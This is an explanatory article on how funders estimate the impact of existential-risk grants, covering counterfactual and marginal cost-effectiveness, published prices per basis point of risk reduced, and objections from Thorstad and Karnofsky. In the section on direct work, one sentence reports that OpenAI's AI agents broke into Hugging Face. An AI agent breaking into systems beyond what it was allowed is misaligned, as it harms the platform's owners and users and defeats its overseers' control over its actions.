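# Measuring the impact of existential-risk grants, movement building and prioritisation research

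## What funders try to measure and why it is hard

Existential risk is the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its future value, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. A few philanthropic funders try to lower it, mainly by paying for work on the dangers of advanced AI and engineered pandemics. A longtermist grant is one that its funder justifies mainly by its effect on the long-run future, usually through lower existential risk. Funders also use the wider term global catastrophic risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, Coefficient Giving includes any severe harm to people on a global scale, so a pandemic that wrecked the world economy would count even if humanity later recovered.

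Some of these grants pay for direct work on existential risks. Others pay for meta-level work, which helps other people do good. One kind is field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem (Coefficient Giving calls it capacity building). Another is prioritisation research, the study of which problems or projects deserve money and effort.

A single grant round in 2025 included an example of each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the grants that twelve evaluators recommended to the investor Jaan Tallinn. They recommended $1.5 million for direct work by SecureDNA, whose software checks orders for synthetic DNA for sequences that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. They also recommended $289,000 for field-building by ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers,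 and $166,000 for prioritisation research by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, which studies how to compare very different causes.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and that its technical AI safety grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, according to a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round and estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track of its 2026 round, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round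 Application Announcement*. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs pooled funds. Its *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual source of small early grants, is closing. EA Funds, which houses it, says the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In the summer of 2026, EA Funds announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million to start. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May to split donations between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Maja Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that its first distribution was more than $700,000, only part of which went to catastrophic risks.

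### From a dollar to a change in risk

All of these funders rely on the same chain of cause and effect. A dollar buys an output, such as a trained researcher or a piece of software. The output changes what some people or institutions do. Those changes lower the probability of a catastrophe, and that reduction has some value.

The history of MATS illustrates how much of this chain a funder can observe. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the programme, $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Berger, MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. The link from money to output is therefore easy to observe. The next link is partly observable, since MATS reports that over 80% of its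 alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Nobody has observed what effect those alumni have had on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a funder has to argue for that link, model it, or ask people to estimate it.

Direct work involves fewer steps between a grant and its effect on risk, but that effect is still hard to measure. SecureDNA can count the orders it has screened and the companies that use its software, but if someone with bad intentions gives up because of the screening, there is no event to record. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, an AI safety group, with a grant of $36 million. Stan (2026) describes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* how OpenAI brought the group in to investigate after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing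 AI models. That is good evidence that the grant bought expertise a leading developer wanted, but it doesn't show how much safer the investigation made anyone.

Prioritisation research has the longest causal chain, because it must first change where other people's money goes, and that money must then have its own chain of effects. The Cross-Cause Fund is unusual because the first link is almost automatic. The fund distributes donations in the proportions that Rethink Priorities' model recommends, so anyone can see how much money the research directed. It is still just as hard to observe whether the new split does more good than the donors' own choices would have done.

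Evaluators should be more modest when a result depends on a long chain of steps. If four independent steps each have an even chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is one in sixteen. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) suggests roughly correcting for this by scaling down an estimate of impact in proportion to the number of steps, or people, that the result depends on.

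The last link, from lower risk to value, depends on how much an extinction would destroy. *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, a post from the charity evaluator SoGive, contains six estimates of the number of beings that would be lost to an extinction this century. They differ enormously, partly because people give different moral weight to different kinds of beings. Funders who only compare extinction-risk grants with each other can leave this number out, since it multiplies both sides equally, and measure the reduction in risk in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They need the number when they compare such a grant with malaria nets.

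### Counterfactual and marginal impact

Even when funders can observe a grant's results, they have to estimate how many of those results the grant caused. Suppose a fellowship spends $1 million to train 20 people, and 14 of them hold safety jobs a year later. That is about $71,000 per researcher. But if nine of the 14 would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it) is five researchers, at $200,000 each.

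Now the fellowship asks for another $500,000 to add ten places. It has already taken the applicants it could help most. Of the next ten, two go on to safety jobs, and one of them would have done so anyway, so the new money buys one additional researcher for $500,000. A donor deciding today needs this last figure, the marginal cost-effectiveness, which measures the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar already spent. The programme's records contain only the first figure, and the other two depend on guesses about what people would have done without the fellowship.

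The 80% that MATS reports corresponds to the 14 in this example. MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants, and the people it accepts are likely to have had other ways into the field. The counterfactual share must therefore be lower than 80%, but how much lower cannot be calculated from the reported figure.

The same question applies to the money. If there is an even chance that another funder would have paid for the ten extra places, the donor's $500,000 accounts for only half a researcher in expectation, plus whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. To estimate that chance, a donor has to know many organisations' plans. Longview Philanthropy offers to spare donors the work of investigating each charity's "counterfactual likelihood of funding" in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its public fund. Credit can also be counted more than once, because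 if three programmes helped the same researcher, each can claim the whole career.

Marginal thinking has shaped how the large funders operate. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, moving money between funds until the next dollar would do as much good in one as in another. A funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant, applies the same idea to single decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators to write down a marginal utility function for every applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. Berger adds that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above the bar, but only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation. An evaluator who only ranks submitted applications will give that work no credit.

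How much a marginal dollar achieves is also about to change. Berger projects that new AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Much of this will go to causes other than existential risk, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. But if even a small part of it reaches the field, the best opportunities will get funding sooner and the next dollar will achieve less. Sempere says that if another billionaire funded all the plausible AI safety research, funders would have to update or discard his benchmark for that work.

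### Why the outcome gives no feedback

In most charity work, people eventually discover errors of this sort. If a malaria programme does not work, children keep dying at the old rate and somebody can count the deaths. In his letter's list of successes, Berger gives a number of lives for global health (over 100,000) and a number of animals for farm animal work (over 3 billion). But for AI safety, he writes that Coefficient Giving got a field started and that its grantees went on to do important work. That claim is about the middle of the causal chain, and the evidence does not support claims much further along it.

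An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and whether it happens is almost no evidence of whether a grant reduced the risk. Suppose the risk this century is 10%, which is within the 7% to 30% that Sempere subjectively assigns to something like the next hundred years, and that a grant would lower it by one basis point, to 9.99%, if it worked. The probability of a safe century is then 90.01% if the grant worked and 90% if it didn't, so surviving the century should raise the odds that it worked by a factor of only about 1.0001. If the catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to evaluate the grant, and the evidence would be almost as weak, because the probability of that outcome was 9.99% if the grant worked and 10% if it didn't.

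Funders cannot repeat the century with and without a grant to see whether it lowered existential risk. Even if they could, distinguishing a 10% risk from a 9.99% risk by the usual standards of a clinical trial (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would take about 140 million worlds that received the grant and another 140 million that did not.

Experts can disagree indefinitely about how a grant affects existential risk, because no later event will show who was right. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, three groups of evaluators could consider the same pool of applications. One group made the entire recommendation for MATS, and a different group made the entire recommendation for Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team. That the other groups recommended nothing for these applicants doesn't prove they thought the work worthless, since the groups had different aims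 and budgets, and an applicant needs less money once someone else has funded it.

A long list of grants also helps less than one might hope. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If one grant in a hundred produces nearly all the value, a funder who makes 50 grants has a 60% chance of having backed none of the successes. Luck could therefore explain a bad record, or a good one that depends on a single grant.

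### Ten ways to estimate impact anyway

Some years ago, SoGive commissioned Sempere, a forecaster and researcher who has published several attempts to put numbers on longtermist work, to review the remaining methods. He posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 July 2026, calling it "very old work". Its numbers are more dated than its list of methods, and one input, a count of people working in AI safety, is from 2022. He rates ten strategies for setting a cost-effectiveness threshold on whether they are feasible and whether he would recommend them.

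| Strategy | What it involves | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Fund some cases at random and compare the results | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Divide credit by averaging what each contributor adds across all possible combinations | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Compare cases that chance has separated, such as applicants just above and just below an admission bar | Unlikely | No |
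| Direct reduction in existential risk | Estimate the chance of success at each step and the size of the effect | With effort | Maybe |
| Relative value comparison | Ask several people how much more one project is worth than another, and build a scale | Yes | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Count papers, insights or policy contacts, adjusted for quality | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks or thresholds | Ask whether a project is clearly good enough or clearly too weak to fund | Yes | Yes |
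| Other funders as a benchmark | Ask whether a project beats a gift to an existing fund | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Rely on the judgement of experienced grantmakers | Yes | In moderation |
| Impact rubric | Add up points on a checklist | Yes | No |

The word "impossible" applies to trials that measure existential risk itself. Sempere allows that an evaluator could run a trial on an intermediate outcome. For example, a fellowship could admit some borderline applicants by lottery over several cohorts and follow both those admitted and those rejected. Few organisations in the field have randomised anything, and most types of project are too few or too varied to give a usable sample. Fellowships are the exception, and his low rating for natural experiments seems too harsh for them because they have applicants on both sides of an admission bar every year.

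Sempere recommends intermediate outputs because people can count them, but counts alone can't compare organisations that produce different things. To decide how many research papers equal one useful conversation with a policymaker, an evaluator needs either a direct estimate of risk reduced or a comparison of relative values, and Sempere rates both methods only "maybe". Thresholds require less precision, because a funder who has settled on a price per basis point of risk reduced can reject a hopelessly expensive project without knowing exactly how good it is.

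Sempere objects to rubrics because points do not add up the way value does. A project with twice its rival's score may be worth a hundred times as much, or it may be worth less if the rubric gives too little weight to what matters most. When other funders are the benchmark, a good project can go unfunded if every funder defers to the rest and takes their silence as a bad sign. Two funders who both like the same project best may also each hold back, hoping the other will pay for it. Sempere decided against using the Long-Term Future Fund, the obvious candidate for a benchmark, partly because, he writes, it tended to spend about an hour on each grant.

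The remaining option is expert intuition, which he thinks is more common among grant evaluators and accepts only in moderation. He sees no quick way to stop relying on it, because the field has built too little infrastructure for making estimates that could replace it.

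## Estimates of risk reduced per dollar

A direct estimate of what a longtermist grant achieves needs three numbers:

value per dollar = (absolute reduction in risk × value at stake) ÷ cost

The reduction has to be absolute, measured in percentage points of the total chance of catastrophe. Cutting a 10% risk by a hundredth of itself lowers it to 9.9%, a fall of ten basis points, while the same relative cut to a 1% risk is a fall of one basis point. Authors write "a 1% reduction" for both, and sometimes for a fall from 10% to 9%, so readers have to check which they mean.

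Suppose a project costs $1 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by 1.5 basis points, or 0.00015. About 8 billion people are alive, so the project saves 1.2 million lives in expectation, at $833 each. It will almost certainly save nobody, and the average comes entirely from a small chance that it saves everybody. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the malaria nets GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024, and $3,500 for its cheapest programme, vitamin A supplements. On these figures, the existential-risk project saves between four and seven times as many lives per dollar in expectation.

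Rethink Priorities, which now runs the Cross-Cause Fund, published a more favourable result in 2023. It calculated that existential-risk work becomes ten times as good as malaria nets at about 1.5 basis points of risk reduced per billion dollars. That result needs some extra assumptions, most importantly that future people count. Rethink Priorities gave equal weight to everyone living in the next 120 to 180 years, and assumed that population and quality of life would stay near today's level or rise slightly. It also counted years of healthy life instead of lives. At 1.5 basis points per billion, it credited existential-risk work with about 200 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with about 19 for nets. The figure of 200 implies that roughly 1.3 trillion years of life are at stake.

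People alive today have far fewer years than that to lose. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counted 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years. With that number in the formula, the same project produces 37 years of life per $1,000, only about twice as much as nets. The advantage looked bigger when measured in lives saved because nets mostly save small children, who have more years left than the average person. By this count, about four-fifths of the benefit that Rethink Priorities found goes to people who are not yet born. Rethink Priorities also assumed a funder with no aversion to risk, and its 1.5 basis points is an average that already allows for projects that do nothing or backfire.

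### What a basis point is worth, what it costs and what to pay

Published figures in dollars per basis point answer at least three different questions, and people often compare them as if they all answered one.

How much a reduction is worth depends on what else the money could do. If only people alive today count, reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so a funder who would otherwise buy malaria nets at $5,500 per life saved should be willing to pay up to $4.4 billion for it. SoGive's post on thresholds used the same method with £5,000 per life and reached £4 billion. At the other extreme, SoGive supposed that extinction would destroy 5 × 10^55 future lives, which made a basis point worth £2.5 × 10^55. That figure is no use for deciding what to pay, because all the money in the world comes to about £10^14 at most. Governments value a life much more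 highly than charities do. US agencies use around $10 million when they set safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). At that rate, a basis point is worth about $340 billion for the American population alone.

The cost of reducing existential risk depends on the available projects. In the example above, it would be $667 million per basis point whether the future held ten people or 10^50.

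The most a funder should pay per basis point of risk reduction depends on its budget and the costs of all the projects it could fund. Suppose it has $1 billion. It can buy three basis points for $100 million each and two more for $350 million each, but after that the cheapest project costs $2 billion per basis point. It should turn that project down, even though a basis point is worth $4.4 billion, because paying for it would mean giving up cheaper ones. If a new donor then gives the funder another $10 billion, it should fund the project. The most it should pay per basis point has risen from $350 million to $2 billion, although the value of the future and the cost of every project have stayed the same.

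### The published prices

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known high figure on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021. She estimated that research to speed up the response to new pathogens would cost about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. The number comes from dividing some billions of dollars by the small fraction of a world they would save, and is not a proposed budget. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether longtermist work could absorb far more money and still do some good, so it picked a project that could use a lot of money and made conservative assumptions. The figure is therefore a bound, and Open Philanthropy expected its last longtermist dollar to do at least this well.

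Later that year Linchuan Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should be willing to pay for one basis point of risk reduction. Vasco Grilo's *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (2022) lists several of the answers, and one sent privately, alongside Cotra's figure. The table converts them to prices and adds the price per life each implies if only the 8 billion people now alive count.

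| Who answered | Price per basis point | Per life, counting only the living | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | $20 billion | $25,000 | Conservative estimate for one very large project |
| Anonymous | $100 million to $10 billion | $125 to $12,500 | Personal judgement |
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | $1,250 | "Very rough gut estimate" |
| Linchuan Zhang | $100 million, or $300 million if urgent | $125 to $375 | Worked back from one project that people had come round to funding |
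| Simon Skade | $154 million | $190 | Guess about the movement's 50 billionth dollar |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | $43 to $425 | Worked back from someone else's opinion of a fund |

Cotra's price is the only single figure here at which malaria nets are more cost-effective than existential-risk work if only people alive today count. At $1 billion or less, existential-risk work is more cost-effective even on that basis, as long as projects at that price exist.

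None of these people measured what any money had bought. Kiely acknowledged this and called his own method wrong. He started from another person's view that the Long-Term Future Fund was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund, took $4,250 as the cost of saving a life, and calculated what a basis point would have to cost for that view to be true. Nuño Sempere instead estimated what a basis point is worth. One of his calculations assumed 10 billion people, valued each year of each life at $10,000 and discounted the future at 3% a year, which gave $333 billion. This is hundreds of times higher than the other answers because they are estimates of what to pay for a basis point.

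Cotra's number may not be comparable with the others either. David Denkenberger, who works on how to feed people after a global disaster, pointed out to Grilo that the forum users were describing the funding bar in 2021, while Open Philanthropy was describing the last dollar it would ever spend. Grilo replied that the gap came mostly from Open Philanthropy's caution, though both explanations could be right.

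SoGive used the commenters' answers to suggest a range of $100 million to $5.17 billion per basis point, with most answers near $1 billion. Grilo's median was 2.17 basis points per billion dollars, or $460 million per basis point. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers came from people in one small community who could read each other's comments. Zhang warned in 2022 that others might rely too much on his numbers, and by then he thought the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower. The answers are also five years old, and the money available to the field has changed a lot since.

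A few researchers have estimated the cost of reducing risk through particular projects. Grilo converts the results of two papers by Denkenberger, from 2021 and 2022, into basis points of risk reduced. The 2022 figures for AI safety research, after the field has spent $3 billion, are 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion dollars, or $10 million to $5 billion per basis point. For resilient foods, which could keep people alive if something blocked the sun, one of the 2022 paper's two models gives 20 to 20,000 basis points per billion, or $50,000 to $50 million per basis point, for an investment of about $100 million. If the lowest cost were right, a medium-sized foundation could buy more risk reduction than all the forum users together hoped for. But Denkenberger has spent years promoting resilient foods, and SoGive expects such estimates to be biased when they come from the organisations concerned.

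### Prices that count only the living

Many people reject the idea that creating happy people is as good as helping existing ones. On a person-affecting view, an act is good only if it is good for somebody who exists or will exist anyway, so the loss of future generations makes extinction little or no worse. Lewis asked how strong the case for existential-risk work would remain on such a view.

Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years. He took from a biosecurity paper the idea that spending $1 billion a year might cut that risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. That comes to $100 billion over the century for a reduction of one basis point, five times Cotra's figure. His simulation gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis concluded that existential-risk work is less cost-effective than the best global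 health programmes but more cost-effective than marginal health spending in a rich country. He thought his inputs were on the cautious side by the standards of people who work on these risks. If reducing the risk by one basis point cost $1 billion, as Habryka suggested, the same method would give a cost per year of life about a hundred times lower.

The mean of $9,200 is probably too high for a donor who only wants the most years of life per dollar. Lewis also reports that $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year. The figures differ because the first averages the cost per year across simulated cases, while the second divides the total cost by the average number of years saved. A case in which the money achieves almost nothing has an enormous cost per year, so it raises the mean far more than it lowers the expected benefit.

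Lewis's result also depends on which person-affecting view one holds. If only people who exist now matter, a reduction in risk ten years from now is worth less than the same reduction today, because some of those people will have died and anyone born since doesn't count. If everyone who will exist whatever we do matters, a disaster in a hundred years is still bad for the people alive then, so work on later risks keeps more of its value.

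Jones estimates how much a whole country should spend to reduce extinction risk from AI. He assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his March 2025 draft, he values each life at $10 million, gives no weight to future generations, and recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he draws the inputs at random from ranges, the recommended share averages 8.1% and is zero in a third of the draws.

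These recommendations look too high for the inputs. A year of American GDP is about $85,000 per person. On Jones's assumptions, spending that much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a reduction worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000. The draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. Jones's broader point still holds if the risk is larger. At 5%, the lower of the two median answers he cites from a survey of AI researchers, spending a year of GDP would be worth $125,000 per person, more than it would cost.

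### Averages that depend on rare draws

Lewis and Jones both used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The results usually span several orders of magnitude, in which case the mean can be far from any result that is likely under the model.

Grilo's estimate for the climate fund of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises its members on giving, is an extreme case. He put the existential risk from climate change at one basis point (0.01%), the geometric mean of a guess of 0.1% by the philosopher Toby Ord and one of 0.001% by the researcher John Halstead. He divided this by the 3.76 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases he expected people to emit between 2020 and 2100, then multiplied the result by the tonnes the fund could prevent per dollar. For the last figure he relied on Johannes Ackva, who leads Founders Pledge's climate work and was 95% confident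 that the cost lay between $0.0001 and $10 per tonne.

After 10 million draws, the mean was 0.64 basis points per billion dollars and the median was 0.00626. That is about $1.6 billion per basis point using the mean, and about $160 billion using the median.

Almost all of the gap comes from the cost per tonne. Grilo used a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in orders of magnitude, so a cost of one-thousandth of the median is as likely as a cost of a thousand times the median. The very cheap draws raise the average number of tonnes per dollar enormously, while the very expensive ones barely lower it because that number cannot fall below zero. Only about 7% of draws exceed the mean. The best 1% of draws supply 73% of it, and the best 0.1% supply 44%. In that best 0.1%, a dollar prevents more than 270,000 tonnes of emissions, a rate at which $14 million would prevent all the world's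 emissions this century.

A funder who maximises expected value should use the mean only if they believe the tail of the distribution, and nobody does here. If they did, even a small chance of a huge benefit would have value. At the mean rate of 2,340 tonnes per dollar, $1.6 billion would prevent all emissions to 2100. Grilo himself calls the mean an apparent overestimate and notes that it is about 70 times an optimistic figure that Founders Pledge had published for one of its grantees.

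The mean is also very sensitive to the choice of range. If Ackva had given $0.001 instead of $0.0001 as the low end, the median would have fallen by a factor of three and the mean by a factor of 15, to about 0.04 basis points per billion dollars. The fund would then have missed even Cotra's bar. Few people could say confidently which low end was right. Ackva and Matt Lerner, the research director of Founders Pledge, agreed with Grilo that climate work isn't among the best ways to lower existential risk. Lerner added that many members would not otherwise give to effective charities.

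### Thorstad's objection to the size of the future

Estimates that count future people can be far larger than any of these. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that such estimates don't account for how dangerous later centuries may be.

He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected length of the future is then (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% and almost a thousand at 0.1%. Removing all of this century's risk and none of the later risk adds exactly one century in expectation, however high the risk was, because survivors face the same danger in every later century. So people who think that extinction is very likely can't use that belief to show that preventing it has astronomical value. On this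 model, reducing risk by one basis point has less value when the risk is higher, because there is less of a future to protect.

This is a strong objection to the claim that existential-risk work is astronomically better than everything else, but a weaker argument that malaria nets are better. With 8 billion people and a 20% risk in every century, surviving this century preserves an expected five centuries, including this one, or 4 trillion years of life. Reducing the risk this century by one basis point is then worth 400 million years of life, 16 times as much as if only people alive today count. At $1 billion per basis point, each year of life costs $2.50. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses a benchmark of about $100 per year of life for the best global health work.

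That paper does find a case where the benchmark is more cost-effective. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for a million years. Their most favourable model gave a cost of $0.125 to $5 per year of life, and their least favourable gave $31 to $1,600. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and that the programme lowers the risk only in this century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $250 and $1,000 in the favourable model, and to between $60,000 and $3.1 million in the unfavourable one.

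The price per basis point matters as much as the length of the future. Even in the favourable model, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme costs $125 billion to $500 billion per basis point, over a hundred times what most forum users would pay. A funder who believes that some projects can reduce risk for $1 billion per basis point can accept Thorstad's correction and still prefer those projects to nets.

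Thorstad also objects to how people describe reductions in risk and how many people they expect to benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That is true of the cumulative risk over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must be below about 1.6 in a million. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, and nobody alive today can control the risk in the year 500,000. Using a similar calculation for a future of 800,000 years, SoGive valued a one-basis-point reduction in this century's risk at about £30 billion.

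The population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that if recovery from a disaster depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, the loss of, say, a tenth of the population may be permanent. Preventing such disasters could then be worth nearly as much as preventing extinction, whereas people usually assume that humanity would recover from them.

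### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value is to argue that humanity is living through a time of perils, in which risk is temporarily high and then falls permanently to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the value is again about a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not reach the safe period whatever anyone does now.

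Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. People usually think it is high today because technology has become powerful enough to destroy everyone, and technology will become more powerful still. Ord and others expect humanity to grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad finds their account short on detail. He argues that even if all countries acted as one, they would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a single large country has now, and the risk would have to fall by much more than twentyfold. He sets aside the argument that advanced AI could itself manage the remaining dangers, although many of the people he is arguing with would want to start with it, since most existential-risk money now goes to AI.

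The main reply is that funders only have to give the time of perils some chance of being true. In a discussion of the paper, Thorstad granted that even one chance in a million of a strong version would, on many assumptions, make existential-risk work astronomically valuable. If 10^16 people would live in a safe future, a one-in-a-million chance of that future amounts to 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), who defends the original argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10^52 as an example of how many people might live. With that many people, the expected number of lives would be enormous even if the probability were extremely small.

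Thorstad answers that he never expected one objection to settle the matter. He wants to lower the estimates by a few orders of magnitude at a time, by assuming shorter futures and smaller populations and by allowing for risk aversion and doubts about population ethics. He also thinks that anyone who gives a surprising claim a substantial probability should argue for it. His critics reply that they don't find the claim surprising, and that he shouldn't treat his own starting point as the default. This part of the dispute is about prior beliefs, and neither side has evidence that should change the other's view very much.

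But the chance that the future is safe and vast is different from the chance that a given grant will make it so. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, extends the model to single years and lets the effect of an action last for any length of time. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands. If the law prevents a catastrophe while it is in force, and the danger has passed by the time of the repeal, it has saved the whole future. If the danger remains and the catastrophe comes soon after the repeal, the law has gained about five years at most. Most prices per basis point are published without specifying which kind of reduction they are for. Muñoz Morán finds that simple cost-effectiveness estimates are right only in a few special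 cases, usually those in which risk and value stay constant.

### Karnofsky's objection to speculative estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, made a more general objection in 2011. He argued that donors should not take any rough estimate of expected value at face value, even an unbiased one. They already know something about how much good a typical donation does, and they should combine that prior belief with the new estimate, giving each a weight that depends on how reliable it is. If both follow a bell curve, the weight on the new estimate is

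prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

and the prior gets the rest.

Suppose a donor thinks that a typical opportunity is about as good as malaria nets, give or take a factor of ten. A model estimates that one project is 1,000 times as good, with an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. Measured in orders of magnitude, the prior has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 4, so the estimate gets a fifth of the weight. A fifth of three orders of magnitude is 0.6, so the donor should conclude that the project is about four times as good as nets. The same adjustment reduces the figure for the project at the start of this section from 6.6 times as good as nets at saving the living to about one and a half times.

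The mean shrinks less than the median. The donor's adjusted belief has a median of four, but it still has a long upper tail, which raises its mean to about 33. A donor who maximises expected value and trusts the lognormal shape would therefore still act largely on the tail, much as in Grilo's climate model. Karnofsky's argument is strongest with an ordinary bell curve, where extreme values are so unlikely that a wild estimate hardly moves the prior.

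Defenders of existential-risk work mostly dispute the choice of prior. If a donor bases a prior for lives saved per dollar on ordinary charities, no evidence will make a project look thousands of times better than bed nets. The donor could instead form a prior about the share of extinction risk that a dollar removes, shrink the estimate of that share towards the prior, and then multiply by the value at stake. The size of the future would then count in full. Defenders add that few people have worked carefully on these risks, so some cheap and effective projects may still be unfunded.

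But donors have no past results from which to form the second kind of prior. They have only other estimates, many from people whose jobs depend on donors believing them. That is a reason to shrink the estimates more, but it doesn't establish how much more.

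## Simulation models that compare causes

Most estimates of risk reduced per dollar compare one project with malaria nets and use one author's inputs. Rethink Priorities has built two models that put global health, animal welfare and existential risk on a single scale and let users replace the default inputs with their own. It published the first in 2023, mainly to show how uncertain such comparisons are. Since May 2026 it has used the second to decide where donors' money goes.

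### The 2023 model

Users of the 2023 model enter a range of values for each input, such as the yearly risk of extinction or the number of hens a campaign would help. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 draws. Rethink Priorities reports the results in years of healthy human life per $1,000. For global health, it takes figures from evaluators such as GiveWell and places ranges around them. For animals, it multiplies the number helped by the improvement in their welfare, then reduces the result to allow for the chance that the species feels nothing and for differences in how much its members can feel. For existential risk, it counts the extra years people live because of the project.

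The 2023 model also treats a project's success as random. Suppose a campaign would be worth 100 units if it succeeded, but has a 30% chance of failing. A simpler model would record 70 units in every draw, while the 2023 model records 100 in about 70% of the draws and nothing in the others. The mean is the same, but a donor who dislikes wasting money can see how often the campaign would achieve nothing.

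An existential-risk project in this model lowers the yearly risk by some proportion for a few decades and has no effect after that. In the vast majority of draws it achieves nothing, because no catastrophe was coming or because the project failed to stop it. A project that lowered the risk by one basis point would change the outcome in about 15 of the 150,000 draws, and the mean would depend on how many people happened to live afterwards in those 15.

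By default the model stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users can remove that cut-off, in which case humanity eventually spreads into space at a constant speed in every direction. The settled region is then a growing sphere, and if habitable systems are evenly spread, the total number of years that people live grows roughly as

speed of settlement³ × time until extinction⁴

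Settling space ten times as fast multiplies the total value by 1,000, and surviving ten times as long multiplies it by 10,000. Doubling the value of each life only doubles the total. Rethink Priorities therefore found that the time until extinction and the speed of settlement matter most, although nobody knows much about either.

When the model allowed for a long future, the mean of 150,000 draws could be positive on one run and negative on the next, because projects sometimes backfire. The mean became stable only after billions of draws. On inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, existential-risk work then had the highest expected value, and the best animal welfare work was well ahead of the best global health programmes. Even for fairly ordinary projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs.

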